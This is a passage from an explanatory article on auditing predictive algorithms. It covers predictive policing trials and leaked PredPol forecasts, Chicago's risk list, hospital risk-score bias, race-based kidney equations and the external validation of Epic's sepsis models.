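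The trial targeted property crime for three months and violent crime for another three. With marked cars, the predicted areas had an estimated 31% less property crime than expected, and 40% less in the following eight hours, but crime counts in such small areas were too low for the researchers to be confident of the effect. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings did not reduce crime. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a review from the US Justice Department, concludes that most of the evidence suggests that the trial did not have the intended effect. It also reports a significant rise in violent crime in the roll-call districts, compared with those that policed as usual.

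Even if the marked cars prevented thefts, the forecast may not have been the reason. The comparison districts had neither the software nor a car dedicated to high-risk places, and the same car might have done as well with an ordinary map. The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials tested the software more directly because officers in both arms had a map to follow.

A controlled experiment in Pittsburgh that used predictions of serious violence had more favourable results. Patrols reportedly prevented crime without leading to over-policing arrests of racial minorities during the study. Atlanta's police also reported good results from PredPol in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones that used it and rose elsewhere, according to the R Street Institute. But the choice of zones wasn't random, and police often introduce a new tool where crime has recently been unusually high and would probably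 have fallen anyway.

### Leaked forecasts from 38 places

The trials covered only a few police departments that had agreed to take part, but journalists were able to study many more places. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found PredPol's reports on an unprotected server linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. Together with The Markup, it analysed 5.9 million forecasts from 2018 to 2021 for 38 American cities and counties.

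The reporters used census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, they took the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts and compared their residents with the whole population.

| Group | Jurisdictions, out of 38, where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households earning less than $45,000 | 27 |
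| Households earning more than $200,000 | 8 |

Many of the Whiter and better-off neighbourhoods went years without a forecast, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). But the pattern was far from uniform. Across all block groups, the typical correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share of residents was only 0.16. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend, in some cases because the software had forecast crime in shopping-centre car parks in wealthy, mostly White areas.

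Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so data at that level could hide differences between streets. The reporters checked 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the forecasts concentrated on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. The main analysis may therefore understate the racial gap.

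The most extreme case was Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas. PredPol's software predicted an assault there 3,276 times in 614 days, or about five times a day. Police made 31 arrests at the complex in that period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company replied that the department had set up too many shifts and was getting repeat predictions.

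Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, said that the software had no information about who lived in an area, and that if some places received more boxes, it was because their residents reported more crime. This may well be true of many of those places. But the Bogotá simulation showed that reports can misrepresent where crime happens, and the leaked files contain no independent measure of crime to check his explanation against. MacDonald also objected that the files included test reports for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup had analyzed only forecasts from dates when it could confirm that a department was a customer.

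PredPol said it told police not to forecast drug crime and other offences that depend on officers' discretion. Its software still made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, where the police chief called it "a useless tool". Of the 13 police agencies that replied to the reporters, 11 had stopped using it. The police in Decatur, Georgia, still used it and said it helped them use their patrols more efficiently.

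The reporters could not find out what the forecasts led officers to do. Nearly every department refused to release records of whether officers had visited the boxes. In the places that provided arrest data, the number of forecasts in an area was not strongly related to the number of arrests from week to week.

### Wrong forecasts, unequal targeting and harm to a person

The leak revealed a racial gap in targeting, but separate evidence is needed to determine how often the forecasts were right and whether they harmed anyone.

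The Markup's later study of Plainfield found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts, under half a percent, matched a reported crime. Any forecast for one small box on the map and one shift will usually be wrong, so a low hit rate alone doesn't show that the software was useless. It becomes evidence against a forecast when another method does better with the same number of boxes. In the Los Angeles trial, officers received about 8,700 boxes on algorithm days, and 81 crimes took place inside them, or roughly one for every 100 boxes. Even so, the algorithm's forecasts caught about twice as much crime as the analysts' did. The two cities' hit rates aren't directly comparable, because Los Angeles counted any of three types of crime, while a Plainfield forecast had to get the type right.

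The hit rate still matters a great deal for how officers should behave. If 99 boxes in 100 have no such crime during the shift, a person's presence in one is almost no reason to suspect them.

A wrong forecast or unequal targeting harms residents only when someone acts on the forecast. Plainfield's records showed that officers visited fewer than 2% of the boxes, so even a large racial gap there would have had little effect. But a correct forecast of burglary can still lead to a needless search of a passerby. To trace a harm to the software, an investigator must know what the officer saw on the screen, what the officer did, and what would probably have happened without the forecast. The Markup asked departments whether any arrest had resulted from an officer being at a predicted location, and those that answered said no or that they didn't know of any.

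The designs therefore complement each other.

| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a forecast changes crime or arrests, compared with the alternative in the trial | Bias that both arms share, and slow feedback |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, before patrols disturb the outcome | Unreported crime, and any effect on people |
| Analysis of where forecasts fall | Which groups live in the targeted places | Whether the forecasts were right, and whether police followed them |
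| Comparison with later crime reports | The hit rate | Unreported crime |
| Inspection of a force's files and staff | How police used the tool and whether they followed the rules | What would have happened without it |

### Records made during unlawful policing

None of these checks can correct records that were false from the start. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Through such practices, police can record crimes that never happened, for example by arresting people on planted evidence, and omit or understate real ones by ignoring or downgrading complaints.

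The study shows that police had unreliable records they could have fed into their software. It does not measure how much those records changed the forecasts, and in some places secrecy made it impossible to find out which data a system used. PredPol replied that it doesn't use arrests, but this answers only part of the criticism, because officers can also discourage victims from reporting crimes or record their complaints incorrectly. Chicago is the study's clearest example, because the city's model drew directly on arrest records made during a period of unlawful policing.

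### Chicago's list and other scores for individuals

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and its successor, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The list grew from a few hundred names in a 2013 pilot to 398,684 in one later version, according to the magazine Filter. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a copy in 2017 and found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of them with no record of violence.

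One purpose of the list was to protect people, and police and outreach workers visited those with high scores to warn them and offer help. But scores also appeared in arrest records, and police used them to choose people for targeted raids, as described in KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. A wrong score could therefore lead to an unnecessary raid as well as an offer of help that someone didn't need.

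RAND researchers evaluated the 2013 pilot by comparing the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, so the programme did not seem to protect them. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, an arrest isn't evidence that the score was right, since the score helped cause it. The comparison was not randomised, and people on the list may have differed from the others in ways the records didn't capture. The police department replied that RAND had studied an early version of the model and that later ones were better.

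The inspector general still had concerns about the later versions. Its announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, lists unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak controls among them. The department had already told the inspector general in August 2019 that it planned to stop using the program, and it stopped that November.

Pasco County, Florida, ran a harsher programme. The sheriff's office listed people it expected to commit crimes, and deputies went to check on them more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of those listed was a minor, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation that The Markup summarises. The sheriff's office defended the programme as a way to reduce crime, but in a 2024 settlement it admitted violating the constitutional rights of residents who had sued. This is much more direct evidence of harm than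 a gap in targeting, because it concerns what deputies did to particular people, though it does not show how accurate the predictions were.

In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general reviewed both PredPol and a separate list of "chronic offenders" in 2019. The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime and found that officers had applied the list's criteria inconsistently. According to logs, officers spent less than a minute at most of PredPol's locations and more than an hour at a few. In the trial several years earlier, visits had averaged 20 minutes. The brief visits may not have reproduced any effect that patrols had in the trial. The department dropped the list in 2019 and PredPol in April 2020, saying it dropped PredPol because of its cost during the pandemic.

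### Forecasting programmes since 2025

Many police forces have abandoned a particular product but continued forecasting. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used predictive tools. It found that 32 forces had tried to predict crime by area and 11 had tried to predict which individuals would offend. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the tools repeat the racial bias in records of stops and arrests. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that concentrating officers where people report the most crime is a sensible use of limited resources. The report is good evidence of how widely British police use these tools, but it did not test their accuracy or compare them with ordinary crime maps. In August 2025, the UK government announced that it wanted an AI-assisted crime map covering England and Wales by 2030.

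In the United States, the newest programmes score movements as well as places and criminal records. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that an algorithm in the Border Patrol's licence-plate programme flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop the driver, often for a minor offence such as speeding or failing to signal. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies and constitutional protections govern their use.

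One driver, Alek Schott of Houston, sued after Texas deputies stopped and searched his vehicle and found nothing. A single case can't show how often the program is wrong or whether it singles out one group. Answering either question would require a list of every driver the algorithm flagged, including those whose police reports mention only a traffic offence.

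## Audits of hospital risk scores from patient records

A hospital usually keeps the scores of everyone it ranked, including those for whom it took no action, and continues to record their health. An auditor with access to those records can check whether people with the same score were equally in need, which is almost impossible to check for a police forecast.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind. It examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Places are expensive, so the systems rank patients by predicted need, assuming that those with the greatest needs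 will benefit most.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had no contact with the score's manufacturer until they had finished. They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance claims that went into the scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and costs. They also knew that the manufacturer had trained the model to predict total medical spending in the following year. The model did not use race as an input.

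The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

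At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At equal scores, they also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Based on other studies, the gap in long-term blood sugar would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

At a given score, costs hardly differed between the two groups, so a developer who checked the score against spending, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found it well calibrated for both and passed it. Comparing only how often each group was flagged would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but almost 18% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so an auditor might have concluded that the score favoured them.

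The bias came from using cost as a proxy for health need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients' care. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest difficulties with transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' own bias, but their data can't show how much each contributes.

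The researchers simulated a different ranking to estimate how much help Black patients were losing. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

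The 46.5% is probably higher than any real model could reach, though people often quote it as what a corrected score would achieve. It is probably too high because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded after the hospital had calculated the scores, and they only ever replaced a White patient with a Black one.

### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three models of their own, using the same inputs and method but a different label for each. One label was avoidable costs, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. They trained the models on two-thirds of the records and tested them on the rest.

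| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model selected patients with high costs and many illnesses. But the Black share of the patients selected nearly doubled from the first label to the last. The patients selected by the last model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first. That difference matters to an insurer that wants the programme to save money, but less than it might seem, because care management works mainly by preventing medical crises and raises some other costs, such as primary care.

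Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different in the paper's statistical test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then changed only the label, from future cost to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

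That was a test on past records, and the paper describes putting a better version on the market as a later goal. It is unclear how far the industry has followed. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from an American health policy organisation, discussed this with Obermeyer in June 2026, but there seems to be no public count of the sellers or hospitals that have changed their labels. The 84% is good evidence that a new label can remove most of the gap, but it doesn't show how biased the scores in use today are.

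### How to repeat the comparison

Another auditor could apply the method to almost any score that ranks patients for help.

1. Collect the score and race of everyone the tool ranked, including people who never got the help.
2. Decide what the programme needs to know about patients and choose several measures of it, preferably with different faults. A count of diagnoses depends on who sees a doctor, for instance, while a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's judgement once someone has ordered it.
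3. Compare these measures between groups among people with the same score, especially near the cut-off.
4. Make the same comparison with the proxy label. If the groups match on the label but differ in need, the label is the likely culprit.
5. Train one model for each candidate label and keep everything else the same.
6. Apply the same cut-off to each model on records it has not seen, and compare whom it selects and how much illness and cost they account for.

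If the programme's nurses improve the health of high-scoring patients, the score will seem to have exaggerated those patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. The audit can also miss undiagnosed illness.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present AEquity, a quicker way to compare labels. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train the autoencoder on increasing numbers of records from one group of patients with a given label, such as Black patients with high costs, and measure how fast its errors fall. From this they estimate how many records a model would need to learn the patterns in such patients' data. If the estimate differs between Black and White patients with the same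 label, the label probably picks out different kinds of people in the two groups.

Researchers tested AEquity on the three labels from the Obermeyer audit, using 1,024 records, half from Black and half from White patients. For patients at high risk of large total costs, the estimates of how many records each group would need differed by 0.47 on a log2 scale, or a factor of about 1.4. For chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore identified the same label as the full audit, using 3% of the data. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with all three labels, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

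This makes AEquity useful for screening labels before anyone builds a model, but finding no difference between groups is only weak evidence that a label is unbiased. Suppose doctors missed half of all cases in one group, purely at random. The recorded cases would look like any others, so AEquity would find no difference, although the label would understate that group's illness by half. AEquity can also find a difference for reasons other than a biased label. In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a gap between Black and White participants even when the label was death within one year or five. Death is hard to misrecord, so that gap probably reflects real differences between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone still has to find a better label.

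### Who gets tested

Unequal testing can also distort a label, because in many records, untested patients are counted as healthy. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured racial gaps in testing in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Where possible, they paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit by a White patient of the same age and sex with the same complaint and triage score, which gave about 118,000 pairs.

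| Test | White minus Black testing rate, Boston | White minus Black testing rate, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Black patients were less likely to get a blood culture, which doctors order when they suspect a serious infection, but more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Matching removed most of the difference in raw testing rates. In Boston, it reduced the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

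The remaining gaps are small but not trivial. In Boston, 10.3% of the matched White patients and 9.5% of the matched Black patients had a blood culture. If both groups had infections equally often, and the missing tests would have found infections as often as the tests that were done, the records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. The study can't establish that this happened, because doctors may have tested some White patients needlessly. Nurses may also have assigned triage scores differently by race, although matching without those scores gave similar results.

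Simulations of the effect on models generally assume much larger gaps than those found in Boston and Ann Arbor. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* includes one set of artificial data in which doctors tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test one group as the other, although that group had half the rate of illness. A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a typical AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.82 for one trained only on tested patients. A correction that estimates the missing results reached 0.79 and did more to narrow the gap between groups. The problem can therefore be severe, but these results don't establish that it is severe at the smaller gaps found in the two cities.

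The strongest evidence comes from UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from all its volunteers when they joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the test results with the medical records of 186,449 volunteers.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
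| Share of people with a disease-range result who had no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those people with a diagnosis or treatment on record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by a model trained on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For the last row, the researchers trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, with identical inputs. They then used each model to select 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing. Finding one case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood results, 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, and 33 with random testing.

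The direction of the bias depended on the disease. Among people with undiagnosed anaemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have it recorded within five years, and people in the most deprived areas were 11 points more likely than those in the least deprived. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses would have found only 32% of undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood results would have found 89%. The second model would have found more cases by selecting 74% of non-white participants without a diabetes diagnosis for testing, compared with 26% for the first. With either model, only about 3% of those selected had a disease-range result. Part of the difference may come from the blood test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar.

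Jeong and colleagues also found that later diagnoses are a poor way to judge a model. Of the four anaemia models, the one that best predicted who would later be diagnosed was the worst at identifying who already had blood results in the anaemia range when they joined, so an auditor relying on later records would have picked the wrong model.

These numbers call for some caution because UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than the general population, a single blood test is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably take no action on a borderline result. But borderline results don't explain the shortfall, since the model trained on diagnoses still found 48% fewer cases under a stricter definition of anaemia.

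Few hospitals can test everyone, so some researchers try to estimate what better testing would have found. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the stage at which doctors first detect a disease. If one group's cases are usually advanced when doctors find them, that group has probably had too few tests. The model uses the test results to estimate the likely course of each person's illness, then estimates who would have received a diagnosis if everyone had been tested as often as the best-monitored group.

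The researchers applied their method to chronic kidney disease in British records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of having a urine test in any six months as people without it. An ordinary model predicted too few cases among people without diabetes. The ratio of cases to predictions was 1.55, and the correction brought it to 1.01. But the case count includes cases the method itself estimated, so some of the improvement comes from how cases were counted. Simulated data, where the researchers knew the true cases, provide better evidence, and there the ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.02. The method assumes that the disease only gets worse and that it progresses at the same speed in every group. An auditor would have to justify both assumptions for each illness.

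### Formulas that contain race

Some clinical formulas explicitly include race. The most disputed one estimates kidney function. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly, and use it to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An estimate that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. The older American equations raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that Black Americans had higher creatinine on average, and that researchers assumed this was because they had more muscle. A White patient whose estimate stayed at 52 would be classified as having kidney disease, while a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would have an estimate of 60 and would not. The higher estimate could delay a diagnosis and a place on the transplant list.

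Deleting only the race term, the obvious remedy, makes the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function by more, because the rest of the equation was fitted with that term in place (*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*). *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that the deletion would have classed about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share of Black adults with the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%.

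A task force formed by two American kidney organisations in July 2020 recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race, described in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* and published in 2021. Because one formula now had to fit everyone, it also changed the results of patients who were not Black. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* reports that the share of Black adults with estimated kidney function below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share among other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

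*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that reformers count the million Black patients who gain access to treatment and ignore ten million others who may lose it. It recommends separate equations for Black and other patients. The ten million figure looks too high, at least for this threshold, because a fall of 1.6 percentage points among roughly 220 million adults is about 3.5 million people. The underlying objection is sounder. If Black patients have more creatinine than others with equally healthy kidneys, an equation that uses creatinine but not race will underestimate Black patients' kidney function, overestimate other people's, or both. Using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, would ease this conflict because estimates based on it don't appear to depend on race, but the test costs more and many laboratories don't offer it.

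Correcting the formula did not automatically undo its past effects. From July 2022, American transplant centres had to recalculate how long Black patients had been waiting for a kidney. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had gained waiting time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 gained none because the laboratory records needed to prove their case were missing, and nine had died.

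Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that AI models can inherit the problem in similar ways. They consider four cases: a model whose inputs include race-corrected values, one that uses race directly, one that infers race from proxy variables, and separate models for each race. They find that the intuitive fix leaves bias in place in every case, often because the old corrections affected the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on kidney results from 2015. Deleting the race column doesn't remove the 16% increase already applied to every Black patient's result. The hospital can recalculate those results from the original creatinine, but the records will still reflect the late diagnoses and missing referrals that followed from the old results.

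Checking whether a formula uses race is therefore a poor way to test it for bias. In *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US government, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) found 17 studies of the effects of 18 clinical algorithms. Eleven studies linked 13 of the algorithms to continuing or wider disparities, and five studies linked four algorithms to narrower ones. Fourteen of the 18 did not use race. One of these was a score for allocating lungs. Before it was introduced, 43.8% of Black and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Several scores for ranking critically ill patients in a shortage also did not use race, but they overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Most of the studies modelled what an algorithm would have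 done with past records, so they are better evidence about the scores than about what happened to patients.

### What an outside auditor lacks

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause of the bias because they had the score's inputs, its output, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get more than one or two of these. ProPublica could compare error rates because it had the COMPAS scores and later arrests, but it did not have the developer's formula or training data. Medical records are also confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues could publish only a synthetic copy of theirs.

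A hospital that buys a risk score can check it for bias without seeing the formula. It already holds its patients' scores, diagnoses and test results, so it can test whether some groups are sicker than others with the same score. It needs the seller to confirm what the model predicts, and usually to retrain it. Only the seller is likely to have enough data to learn whether the same fault affects patients elsewhere, as the manufacturer did using data on 3.7 million patients.

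Patient records don't normally include test results for people whom no doctor chose to test. Research projects and screening programmes can supply some. When Jeong and colleagues combined UK Biobank's blood results with the recorded diagnoses into a single label, the model recovered part of the shortfall. A hospital could also test a random sample of its own patients, though this would cost money and most of those tested would be healthy.

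## Sepsis alerts and other tools tested in new places and years

Hospitals and courts often use models trained on other people's records, which are sometimes many years old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the people or conditions it is now used on. External validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or period it was not built on, can reveal when this shift makes the model perform worse. But a model can also fail such a test for other reasons, as the most widely studied American sepsis alert did.

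### Three kinds of shift

One kind of shift is a change in who comes to the hospital, which alters the mix of inputs, P(X). People with the same inputs still run the same risk, so the model's risk estimates can stay correct while its sensitivity and specificity change. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of an Epic index that estimates the risk of death. At a threshold of 45, the index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among adults aged 65 or older. The cancer patients were sicker, so more of them probably scored above 45 whether or not they died, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

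The base rate can also change. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 5% were ill and 24% of alerts were right. If only 2% are ill, and the tool still catches 60% of them and flags 10% of the well, it raises 120 correct alerts and 980 false ones. Only 11% of its alerts are now right, although its AUROC is the same. Its predicted risks are also too high. If ill and well patients otherwise look as they did before, a simple correction is to multiply each patient's odds of illness by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old:

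(0.02/0.98) / (0.05/0.95) = 0.39.

A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 14%.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), is the hardest to repair. Suppose doctors used to order a blood test only for very sick patients and now order it for almost everyone. Having had the test no longer signals danger, and the hospital needs new outcome data to learn how it now relates to the outcome.

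It is hard to guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that looked for shifts in the records of several hospitals. The system detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, but it did detect shifts when another hospital changed how often it ran two other blood tests. Models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the reverse.

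A model's performance can worsen moderately through the passage of time alone. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the original period.

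### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company had developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and in 2021 reported 0.63.

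Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) while alerting on 18% of all stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic disputed the study and argued for a higher alert threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases.

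Different definitions of sepsis may explain much of the gap between the two AUROCs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The fall to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital and a different outcome, and the study can't separate them.

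Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which could make it look as though it had predicted sepsis when a doctor had already suspected it:

1. A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders enter the record, and the patient's score rises.
3. Some hours later, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
4. An evaluator counts the high score as an early warning.

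A second Michigan study, covering 77,582 admissions, tested whether the model mostly repeats what doctors already suspect. Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports an AUROC of 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model's accuracy before any tests or treatment as no better than a coin toss. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. Patients could benefit even if the model mostly repeats doctors' suspicions, because an alert could still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act sooner.

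The second study used the same alert threshold as the first, but only 8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12% in the first. Sepsis was also rarer in the second study, at 4.9% of admissions instead of 6.6%. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same as in the first study, the lower rate of sepsis alone would have reduced the share of correct alerts to about 9%.

The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine hospitals. The two lowest were at hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest at hospitals where 4% to 5% did. The more likely explanation is the kind of patient these hospitals treat, since a higher base rate doesn't by itself lower the AUROC. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients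 had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients can appear to have sepsis when they don't.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, starting when each system began using it. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

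| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better in every system than version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis). Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends much less than version 1 on what doctors already suspect.

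A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth's scores ranked patients best, with the highest AUROC, but its alerts weren't the most reliable. Only 20% of them were right because sepsis was so rare there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of its alerts would have been right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

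The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. These made up 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Infections that patients bring from home are generally easier to recognise than those that begin in hospital, when a patient is already ill with something else.

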